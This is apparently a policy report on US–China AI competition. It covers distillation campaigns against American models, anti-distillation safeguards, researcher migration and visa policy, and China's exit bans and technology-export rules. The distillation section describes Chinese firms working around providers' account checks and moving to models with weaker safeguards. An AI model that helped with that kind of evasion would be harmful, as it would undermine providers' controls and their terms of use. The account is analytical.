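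Z.ai is a better case to test. Anthropic says that Z.ai set out to copy American models' cyber skills shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. Testers could give GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same unpublished tests of cyber skills and of skills that Z.ai had not targeted. If the cyber scores rose much more than the others, distillation would be a likely reason, though Z.ai may also have worked harder on cyber in other ways.

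A Chinese developer's training records would be better evidence than any test, because they would show how much of the data came from American models and at what stage the developer used it. But no Chinese company has a reason to open its records to its accusers. The remaining approach is to cut off Chinese developers' access to the American models' answers and see whether Chinese progress slows. American companies have in effect begun to do this.

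### Stronger safeguards and talks without commitments

Anthropic's first defences did not stop the campaigns. In February it announced software to detect distillation, stricter checks on some kinds of account, and information sharing with other laboratories. In the following months, the number of exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot increased many times over. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the channel was clearly still open, since it carried millions of exchanges in two weeks of July.

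The US government began with diplomacy and public accusations. After the April memo, Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

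Beijing has a reason to be cautious about promising more, because in January eight Chinese agencies issued a policy that encourages distillation to bring cheap AI models into factories. The government documents that Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models, but a general ban on distillation would still hurt the policy. A promise to respect American companies' terms of use would be narrower, but China would have to inspect its own companies' training data to enforce it.

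On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and repeated the accusation that DeepSeek had used it for R1. According to The Next Web, they also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of the distilled data.

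The agencies' account does not match Anthropic's in every detail. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled, including Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one of the distillation cases in its own report, an attempt by Z.ai, involved a model of that class. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic published only selected cases.

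China rejected the advisory and warned it would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). Distillation was still causing friction in mid-November, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. A new American rule on chips took effect on 19 November, the summit's second day.

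The companies' own safeguards had meanwhile improved. Anthropic strengthened its detection software with Fable 5. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes a collected answer less useful for training, and Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. In the one well-described case of the safeguards working, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, got poor results and gave up, according to Anthropic. Z.ai's employees then moved to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

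So Anthropic protected its best model's cyber skills, but Z.ai still had an American model to train on. To close the channel, every company with a model worth copying would have to protect it about equally well, and a company that sells to millions of people cannot inspect each customer closely. Stricter checks also harm honest users. The September advisory recommended that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

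The laboratories cannot control access to some collected answers. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so blocking SenseTime's own access would not have prevented this.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters reported the first evidence that the safeguards were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, that month but had fallen behind schedule, according to two people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

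A person familiar with Moonshot likewise told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes.

A slip from November to the end of December would be a delay of one or two months, and the safeguards caused only part of it. Even that would help an American company, since Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind. But it is far from proof that Chinese developers cannot progress without American answers. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says can match models with two to three trillion weights because of its new design.

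The evidence consists of a few anonymous remarks, and insiders may find it convenient to blame American restrictions for a late model. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model Z.ai used as the base for GLM-5.4, and training runs of that size can go wrong for many reasons unrelated to distillation.

The chip rule of 19 November makes later delays harder to interpret. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to provide American chips to any such data centre that offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s (KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost its overseas computing power entirely, the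 interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

Z.ai probably missed its November target for reasons that predate the rule, unless foreign data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away. The two restrictions now act together and affect each other. A company with fewer chips has more to gain from a teacher model that saves it failed experiments, but it also has less computing power to train on the answers. If Kimi K4 is six months late, nobody will be able to tell from the release date alone whether the safeguards caused the delay.

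Comparing the two companies may help a little in separating the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If both fall behind about equally, and mainly in the skills that Anthropic and OpenAI now guard best, the safeguards probably matter more.

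## Researchers who move: DeepSeek's authors and Chinese graduates abroad

Anthropic cannot stop one of its engineers from taking a job in Beijing the way it can block a suspicious account. People who change employers bring practical knowledge that is missing from papers and code. Policymakers in Washington worry that American universities and laboratories train researchers who then go to work for Chinese rivals. Outsiders have studied this most closely at DeepSeek.

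### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

*Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, traces 356 authors of seven DeepSeek papers, the latest of which presented V4. It extends their 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which covered 223 authors of the first five papers. For the 2025 study, they looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, and listed the institutions linked to that person's papers over the years. An author whose papers named a university in Beijing, then one in California, then one in Beijing again counted as having gone to the United States and returned.

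Of the 356 authors, 271 had known institutions. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese affiliations, slightly below the 55.2% of a year earlier. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty authors had held an American affiliation at some point, and most of them now work in China. They are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, so their 70.3% is not the share of all Chinese researchers abroad who go home. A researcher who had settled at Google would not be in their sample. It is more surprising that almost 30% ended up outside China. Some may have been interns or outside collaborators who moved on, and OpenAlex may have mixed up some of their records with other people's.

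Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared the catalogue's author profiles with publication lists they had compiled separately. They found its precision was "not high", meaning profiles often included other people's papers. They also found the name Zhang Zhiguo linked to three unrelated sets of institutions, probably because three people share it.

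The 2025 Hoover study shows signs of the same problem. Its list of the authors' American affiliations includes Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which seem unlikely employers for people who train language models, and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. The study records Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as having moved to the United States and stayed there, although both co-wrote all five DeepSeek papers. It lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between the two countries, but published profiles place his studies and career in China. *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, a July 2026 post by the makers of the OpenAlex catalogue, warns analysts never to treat a match as proof of a connection.

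Most of these errors make home-grown researchers look as if they had been abroad, because merging two people's records adds institutions. Merging also adds the other person's citations, which may partly explain why the authors with American affiliations look so accomplished. But a student who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything would appear never to have left China. The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. The true share of home-grown authors could therefore be higher than 53.5%, and American visa rules could not have prevented their training in China.

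### Most who came have stayed, but a smaller share now comes

Most researchers who did go to the United States have stayed there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, perhaps the world's top AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Because the group is only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

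In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Their study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, of whom 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led by 46% to 27%.

These results are compatible because China gained most of its share from people who never left. The table uses Ma and Yang's figures, with the third and fourth rows calculated from the first two by multiplication.

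| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates working in China, as a share of all authors | 26% | 39% |
| Chinese graduates working abroad, as a share of all authors | 20% | 18% |
| All authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |

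Chinese universities produced a larger share of the authors, and a larger proportion of their graduates stayed in China. If that proportion had remained at 57%, Chinese graduates working in China would have made up 32% of all authors in 2025 instead of 39%. The two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. The share of authors who were Chinese graduates working abroad fell only from 20% to 18%, and their number may have increased because the conference was growing quickly. The United States still has 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

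The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is compatible with Carnegie's 87 out of 100, because many in that group already had jobs in the United States, while new graduates have fewer ties to keep them there. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports a similar guess from a doctoral student at the University of Texas, who said that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed and 30% went back.

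Ma and Yang think Chinese graduates stay at home because China's AI industry offers them more jobs and because American visas have become harder to get. They do not separate the two effects. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2025 Carnegie study, told Nikkei Asia that China now has many opportunities to work at the forefront of AI but had very few five or ten years ago, according to a report republished by KrASIA. Some of the change would therefore have happened under any visa policy.

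### How reliable the counts are

*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang took researchers' career histories from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. Researchers enter these histories themselves, which avoids most confusion between people with the same name, but some entries will be out of date. The earlier editions of the study used a much smaller random sample, so the new method could account for part of the change since 2022. For example, the larger sample would overcount China if Chinese doctoral students fill in their profiles more carefully than engineers at Google.

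The Economist applied the older method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It put the shares at 37% for China and 32% for the United States. China's lead is a little smaller by this measure, but it does not depend on the new sample. Estimates for 2022 also vary. Sheehan and Zhuang put the United States at 42% and China at 28% that year, which means the American share has since fallen by eight points instead of 12.

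A more serious problem is that conference figures include only people who publish, and American frontier laboratories have largely stopped publishing their methods. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers, which found that those who move to industry publish less and patent more, and that industry increasingly attracts foreign-born researchers. A Chinese graduate who joins OpenAI may therefore disappear from the NeurIPS figures. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University did in 2025, but Google had begun holding back papers in between, so its fall doesn't show that it lost researchers.

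Chinese researchers also have stronger reasons to publish. The Economist points out that they often need conference papers for promotion, and that the companies that employ them release much of their work openly. The 41% therefore probably overstates China's share of the people working on the most capable models. Staff lists from inside the laboratories give some idea of who is missing, but they are rare and crude. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, although the 483 included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" came from China.

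### What Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu took with them

None of these figures measures what a researcher brings to a new employer, which includes knowledge of what failed. DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading and tree search before it found the simpler method behind R1. If OpenAI had already given up on both, one of its former engineers could have spared DeepSeek the effort by saying so, without taking any files. An experienced engineer can also judge whether a disappointing trial deserves another week of computing time, and knows which former colleagues are worth hiring.

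Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, is the best-known returnee. He graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He finished it in four years, about two fewer than usual, and interned at Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Apple wanted to hire him and he could have gone to Stanford or MIT, but he returned to China in 2019. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. Sheehan and Zhuang instead date his return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot.

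Yang learned to do research at an American university, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential people. Rivals could read those papers without hiring him. He is unlikely to have brought home many secrets from his internships, because Google still published most of its important methods in 2019, and anything he did learn would have been old by the time Moonshot opened. His training and contacts stayed useful for longer. They probably helped him recruit a team and recognise that the Muon optimiser was worth trying on a large model. But Moonshot's papers credit Muon to Keller Jordan's public code, and there is no way to tell whether a founder trained only in China would have overlooked it.

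Yao Shunyu moved after the laboratories had become secretive. He also studied at Tsinghua, then took a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in June 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). By then he had co-written several influential papers, including one that introduced ReAct, a way for a language model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. At OpenAI he worked on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and on Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026). He left in September 2025, and in December the Chinese internet company Tencent appointed him chief AI scientist.

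Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026. It was the company's first major release since hiring Yao, with improved complex reasoning and coding, according to *Former OpenAI research scientist launches new AI model for Tencent* (2026). LabIndex's unsigned profile *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)* says that he had Tencent's training software rebuilt from February and that the new model was ready in less than three months. Zheng (2026) reported in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* that in July Tencent hired a second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, to work on models that handle images and text.

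Yao spent 15 months at OpenAI, working on products whose training the company has not fully described, and seven months later his new employer had a better model. His experience probably helped, but that is an inference from the dates. Tencent's money and the detailed papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot could also explain the improvement, and no public evidence shows that Hy3 uses an unpublished OpenAI method. When Hy3 came out, Tencent was still trying to catch up with ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so hiring a leading OpenAI researcher had not put it ahead of Chinese companies without one.

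Researchers also bring their experience to the United States. He Kaiming studied at Tsinghua and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a design that made very deep neural networks trainable. He now has a permanent post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post. Google could have used ResNet without him because the paper is public, but it would not have had his judgment about what to try next.

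### Co-authors, classmates and conference booths

Knowledge can also pass between researchers who stay where they are. Co-authors see each other's drafts, code and failed attempts long before a paper appears. Yang's papers from Carnegie Mellon list his co-authors but don't record what he has discussed with them since.

Alumni ties are probably at least as important and even harder to trace. The Economist found that Tsinghua graduates made up 4% of NeurIPS authors in 2025, compared with 1% for MIT graduates. Former classmates therefore work for competing laboratories in both countries. A remark to a friend that reinforcement learning is going surprisingly well would be enough to start a search for the method. Friends are less likely to share the exact settings, which are long and technical and which most employees have promised to keep confidential.

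ByteDance was one of the main sponsors of the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, where its recruiters spoke to visitors in English and Chinese, KrASIA reports. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou also had booths where they hoped to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a researcher can start working for a Chinese company without leaving the United States. A Princeton student who was considering ByteDance had heard a rumour that staff at Microsoft's AI laboratory in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and thought it might make more sense to join a Chinese company straight away.

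If American visa officers turned away every Chinese visitor, they would reduce conference attendance and the number of new friendships, but they would not affect existing friendships or video calls.

### American visa policy

The United States has become less accessible to Chinese researchers since 2018, when the government began restricting student visas and discussed banning Chinese students completely. Sheehan and Zhuang write that long delays in renewing visas left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A 2020 presidential order barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering for as long as the suspension lasted. Prosecutors indicted several Chinese scientists, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Chinese enrolment at American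 universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026).

The second Trump administration has gone further and begun to revoke the visas of students with ties to the Chinese government. Some universities have acted under pressure. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China.

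The administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, Stan reports. A frontier laboratory could easily pay this for a researcher it wanted. The most productive industry scientists already earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, according to the study of 42,000 researchers. The fee would be a bigger obstacle for a start-up hiring a new graduate, so it would mainly affect people early in their careers, who already seem the most likely to go home.

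China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreigners generous research grants, but few have accepted, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). It does better at recruiting its own citizens. Under the government's Qiming Plan, returning researchers can earn more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000) a year and get help with housing.

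### Whether keeping researchers out helps the United States

Ma wants the United States to rescind the 2020 order because American progress at the frontier depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Sheehan estimates they do a quarter to a third of American AI research. In the Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished, he said nobody can know how many engage in economic espionage, but he finds it hard to imagine that losses from theft match this contribution. Simon regards openness as the main strength of the American system.

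The security case depends on how much a few people can do. Of the ten researchers in Carnegie's sample who went to China, two founded start-ups and two took leading positions at large technology companies. One of the ten was Yang, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest in China. Secrecy also makes each departure more damaging. In 2019 a returnee mostly knew published work, but an engineer who leaves a frontier laboratory today may know several methods that its rivals lack. American prosecutors have also charged some engineers with taking files, and the Chinese government could put pressure on researchers who have family in China. Zegart and Johnston describe the movement of DeepSeek's authors as "a one-way knowledge transfer", but they want the United States to compete harder for talent rather than shut it out.

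Suppose the United States had never admitted the 100 researchers in Carnegie's sample, and all of them had worked in China instead. The ten who went back would have been in China anyway, so China would have missed only what those ten learned in America. The United States would have lost the work of the other 87, and China would have gained most of it. By this rough comparison, exclusion would have helped the United States only if the American experience of one returnee was worth more than the entire work of almost nine people who stayed. If 28% return, as in The Economist's more recent figure, that number falls to between two and three. The calculation treats all researchers as equally valuable, and a single founder like Yang could change the result, but the 87 may include people just as important to American companies.

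The timing of a government's decision to turn someone away also matters. A 22-year-old who cannot get a student visa has no American secrets to take to a Chinese company, though China gains a talented employee. Someone who loses a work visa after three years at OpenAI takes everything they have learned. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The American government suspected him of being a communist, withdrew his security clearance in 1950 and let him go to China in 1955, where he led its missile development. Forcing out experienced staff is the worst available policy for stopping methods from leaking.

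The United States can decide who enters, but it has few lawful ways to stop researchers from leaving. China, by contrast, has begun to restrict travel by some of its own AI specialists. In California, where most of the frontier laboratories are based, employers cannot enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. A laboratory can limit how many people know the details of its most valuable methods. This would slow its work but protect it whether departing staff joined Tencent or a nearby competitor.

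## China's controls on specialists and algorithms leaving the country

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published regulations that let ministries bar citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country. They took effect on 15 September. By then officials had reportedly told senior AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, and had stopped the head of the start-up Manus from leaving after he sold it to Meta. These measures are the clearest case of a state restricting people's movement to try to keep AI knowledge at home.

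### Whom officials can keep in the country

Article 4 of the regulations gives three grounds for an exit ban, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| What the citizen did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
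| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Broke export control, technology trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

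Of the grounds for an exit ban, the technology ground gives officials the most discretion. It sets no maximum length for the ban and does not require an earlier penalty or conviction. The violation only has to be one that "may endanger" security, which a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) took to mean that the authorities will act before any harm is done.

Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of this exception, someone might learn of a ban only at the airport, according to *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (2026) by Hamamoto, who writes about export controls for a Japanese company. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that people under older kinds of exit ban often find out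 this way. China does not publish its bans, but the same article says the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, after a tenfold increase in five years. Ministries rather than courts will decide the technology cases, so a count of verdicts could miss them.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far the technology ground reaches. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that officials must find a violation and cannot stop people merely because of their job or employer. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, argues that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading. But officials who cannot show a violation can still use Article 12 of the National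 People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), which already let them stop anyone who might endanger national security and interests.

Article 3 could also apply to a researcher who has broken no technology rule. Travellers must give a true and lawful reason when they apply to leave, and officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check it. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has a job interview at OpenAI could be stopped from travelling for making a false statement.

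Officials told foreign and domestic audiences different things about the regulations. The English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), covered safety warnings, applications and travel agents but left out the technology-related ground for barring people from leaving. In a Chinese question-and-answer text carried by Webull, officials said one reason for the regulations was that some people had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology. After the regulations alarmed many Chinese citizens, the country's internet regulator said the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

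By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying the technology ground and no report of anyone stopped under it. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders will learn how China uses its new powers only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

### The export catalogue and the sale of TikTok

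An exit ban on technology grounds depends on what counts as breaking the export rules. The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the basic regulations on technology trade, define a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Licensing a patent, selling a trade secret and providing a technical service all count.

The government's catalogue of sensitive technologies has one part for prohibited exports and another for restricted ones, which need a licence under MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), the commerce ministry's rules for using the catalogue. The exporter applies to its province's commerce department, which works with the science department to review the commercial and technical sides of the deal and decides within 30 working days. The exporter needs this first approval before beginning serious negotiations with a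 foreign buyer.

The catalogue covers far more than AI. Its revision, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), dealt with silkworms, crop seeds and satellite encryption. It also restricted the export of recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or articles each user sees. China published the revision on 28 August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rule, which meant it could not sell TikTok's algorithm without Beijing's permission, and the sale stalled.

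In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The US and Chinese governments agreed on a framework in September 2025, and a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new joint venture. The American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15% each. The joint venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle hosts it in the United States.

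The catalogue gave Beijing an effective veto over TikTok's sale for more than five years, though American politics caused much of the delay. The veto worked because the sale was too large to hide and the buyers wanted legal title. Beijing protected only ownership of the algorithm, which Americans had been using all along. The catalogue also did not stop ByteDance's engineers from publishing a paper and code in 2022 for Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from users' behaviour almost immediately. Outsiders could not rebuild TikTok from these, but they could study part of ByteDance's approach without a licence.

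MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 2023) replaced the 2020 revision and moved technologies with military uses to a separate system of export controls. The AI entries added in 2020 cover applications such as recommendations and speech recognition, not methods for training large language models. Releasing a paper or code for free also seems to fall outside the 2001 definition of an export, because it involves no trade, investment or cooperation agreement. DeepSeek's publication of R1 was therefore probably not a violation that could lead to an exit ban.

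### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis. Its Chinese founders moved the company's headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company. The price was about $2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

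In March, according to reports cited by CISTEC, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. The new regulations took effect six months later, so the government did not need them to keep him in the country. ABC News reports that China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April and required Meta to unwind it.

Unlike TikTok, Manus did not have an especially valuable algorithm. At its launch the agent ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Meta was probably paying largely for the team and its tacit knowledge of how to make agents work reliably. A licence agreement cannot keep that knowledge in China while the people who have it work for Meta, so restricting the chief executive's movements gave Beijing influence that the catalogue did not. Moving the headquarters to Singapore had not protected him, because he was still a Chinese citizen and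 was in China. Cancelling the sale could not erase what Meta's staff had already learned from the Manus team.

The government then made it harder for other start-ups to follow the same route. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). They cover companies that send staff to work abroad, arrange training there or give technical guidance across borders, and provide for security reviews of investments that may affect national security, as described in Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). Investors may not use these means to move prohibited technology out of China, and a founder who did so could now also face an exit ban.

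### Travel limits without a published rule

The travel limits on AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear in any published law. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work, and whom officials consider strategically important, to get approval for foreign trips. Some researchers must also hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

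Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (summarised in 黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). Officials have not banned all travel, and it is unclear whether the requirement covers every family. China had previously applied such limits mainly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. InternetUA adds that officials plan to put more people on the list.

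These limits go further than the regulations because they apply to people who have not broken any rule, and officials do not have to give written reasons. The technology ground in Article 4 covers only the person who committed a violation, so it cannot be the reason a spouse needs permission. Song and Guan describe a similar distinction for public officials. Employers approve travel and keep passports as an internal matter, whereas border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it. The distinction makes little practical difference to an engineer whose employer holds their passport.

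The family rule probably exists because a researcher allowed to attend a conference in San Diego is more likely to come back if the rest of the family has stayed in Hangzhou.

These reports all rely on anonymous sources who spoke to one news agency, and none includes the number of people affected. The case of Manus's chief executive makes the reports more believable.

### Knowledge that crosses without a passport

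An exit ban can stop a DeepSeek engineer from taking a job in California, but not from describing a method in a paper or on a video call. DeepSeek released the weights of V4 and a detailed report on its training in April 2026, after the travel limits on its staff had reportedly begun. Readers of the report could learn how DeepSeek had used the Muon optimizer, but the people who knew which trials had failed needed permission to travel.

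China's technology export rules could in principle apply to a call between two former classmates. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access or cloud storage might count as a transfer of controlled technology. To enforce the rules against such a call, officials would have to know what the classmates said and show that the catalogue of controlled technologies covered it.

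Information also leaves China through AI companies' own products, where travel rules can't stop it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude, and on 23 September Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over it, according to InternetUA.

Recruitment is easier to stop, at least for people already on the government's list. A foreign company can still hire them for an office in China, but it cannot move them to its headquarters without permission. The United States and Japan have no equivalent. Hamamoto notes that their rules restrict giving controlled technology to certain foreigners but do not stop someone who knows the technology from leaving the country.

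The controls also reduce what China learns from abroad, because they keep its most experienced people at home. China's best models still trail the American ones, so a Chinese researcher who visits an American conference will often have more to learn than to give away. American laboratories now publish little about their methods, which makes informal conversation more valuable.

The controls might harm China most by discouraging researchers abroad from returning. A returnee who becomes successful enough may now need permission for a family holiday abroad. In 2025, before most of these controls, The Economist put the share of Chinese conference authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned home at 28%. Suppose 1,000 such researchers finish their degrees and the controls lower that share to 25%. China would gain 250 researchers instead of 280, so the controls would have to prevent 30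 departures to offset the loss in numbers. Preventing fewer might be enough, because the people on the list are senior and most returning graduates are not.

Nobody has yet shown that the controls have discouraged researchers from returning. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before the government takes an interest in them, according to InternetUA. If so, the controls would keep today's leading engineers in China but drive away some of their successors. Anecdotal evidence suggests that ordinary people are worried. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, one Beijing resident said her colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before the regulations took effect, but these colleagues were not AI researchers.

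Later editions of the conference studies could show whether the share of returnees has fallen, though American visa policy and Chinese salaries will also affect it. A quicker check would be to count authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek who present papers in person at conferences abroad, and compare them with Chinese university researchers who are not on the list. A drop only at the companies would suggest the travel limits are working as reported.

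## Theft of trade secrets: the Linwei Ding case and the 2015 pledge

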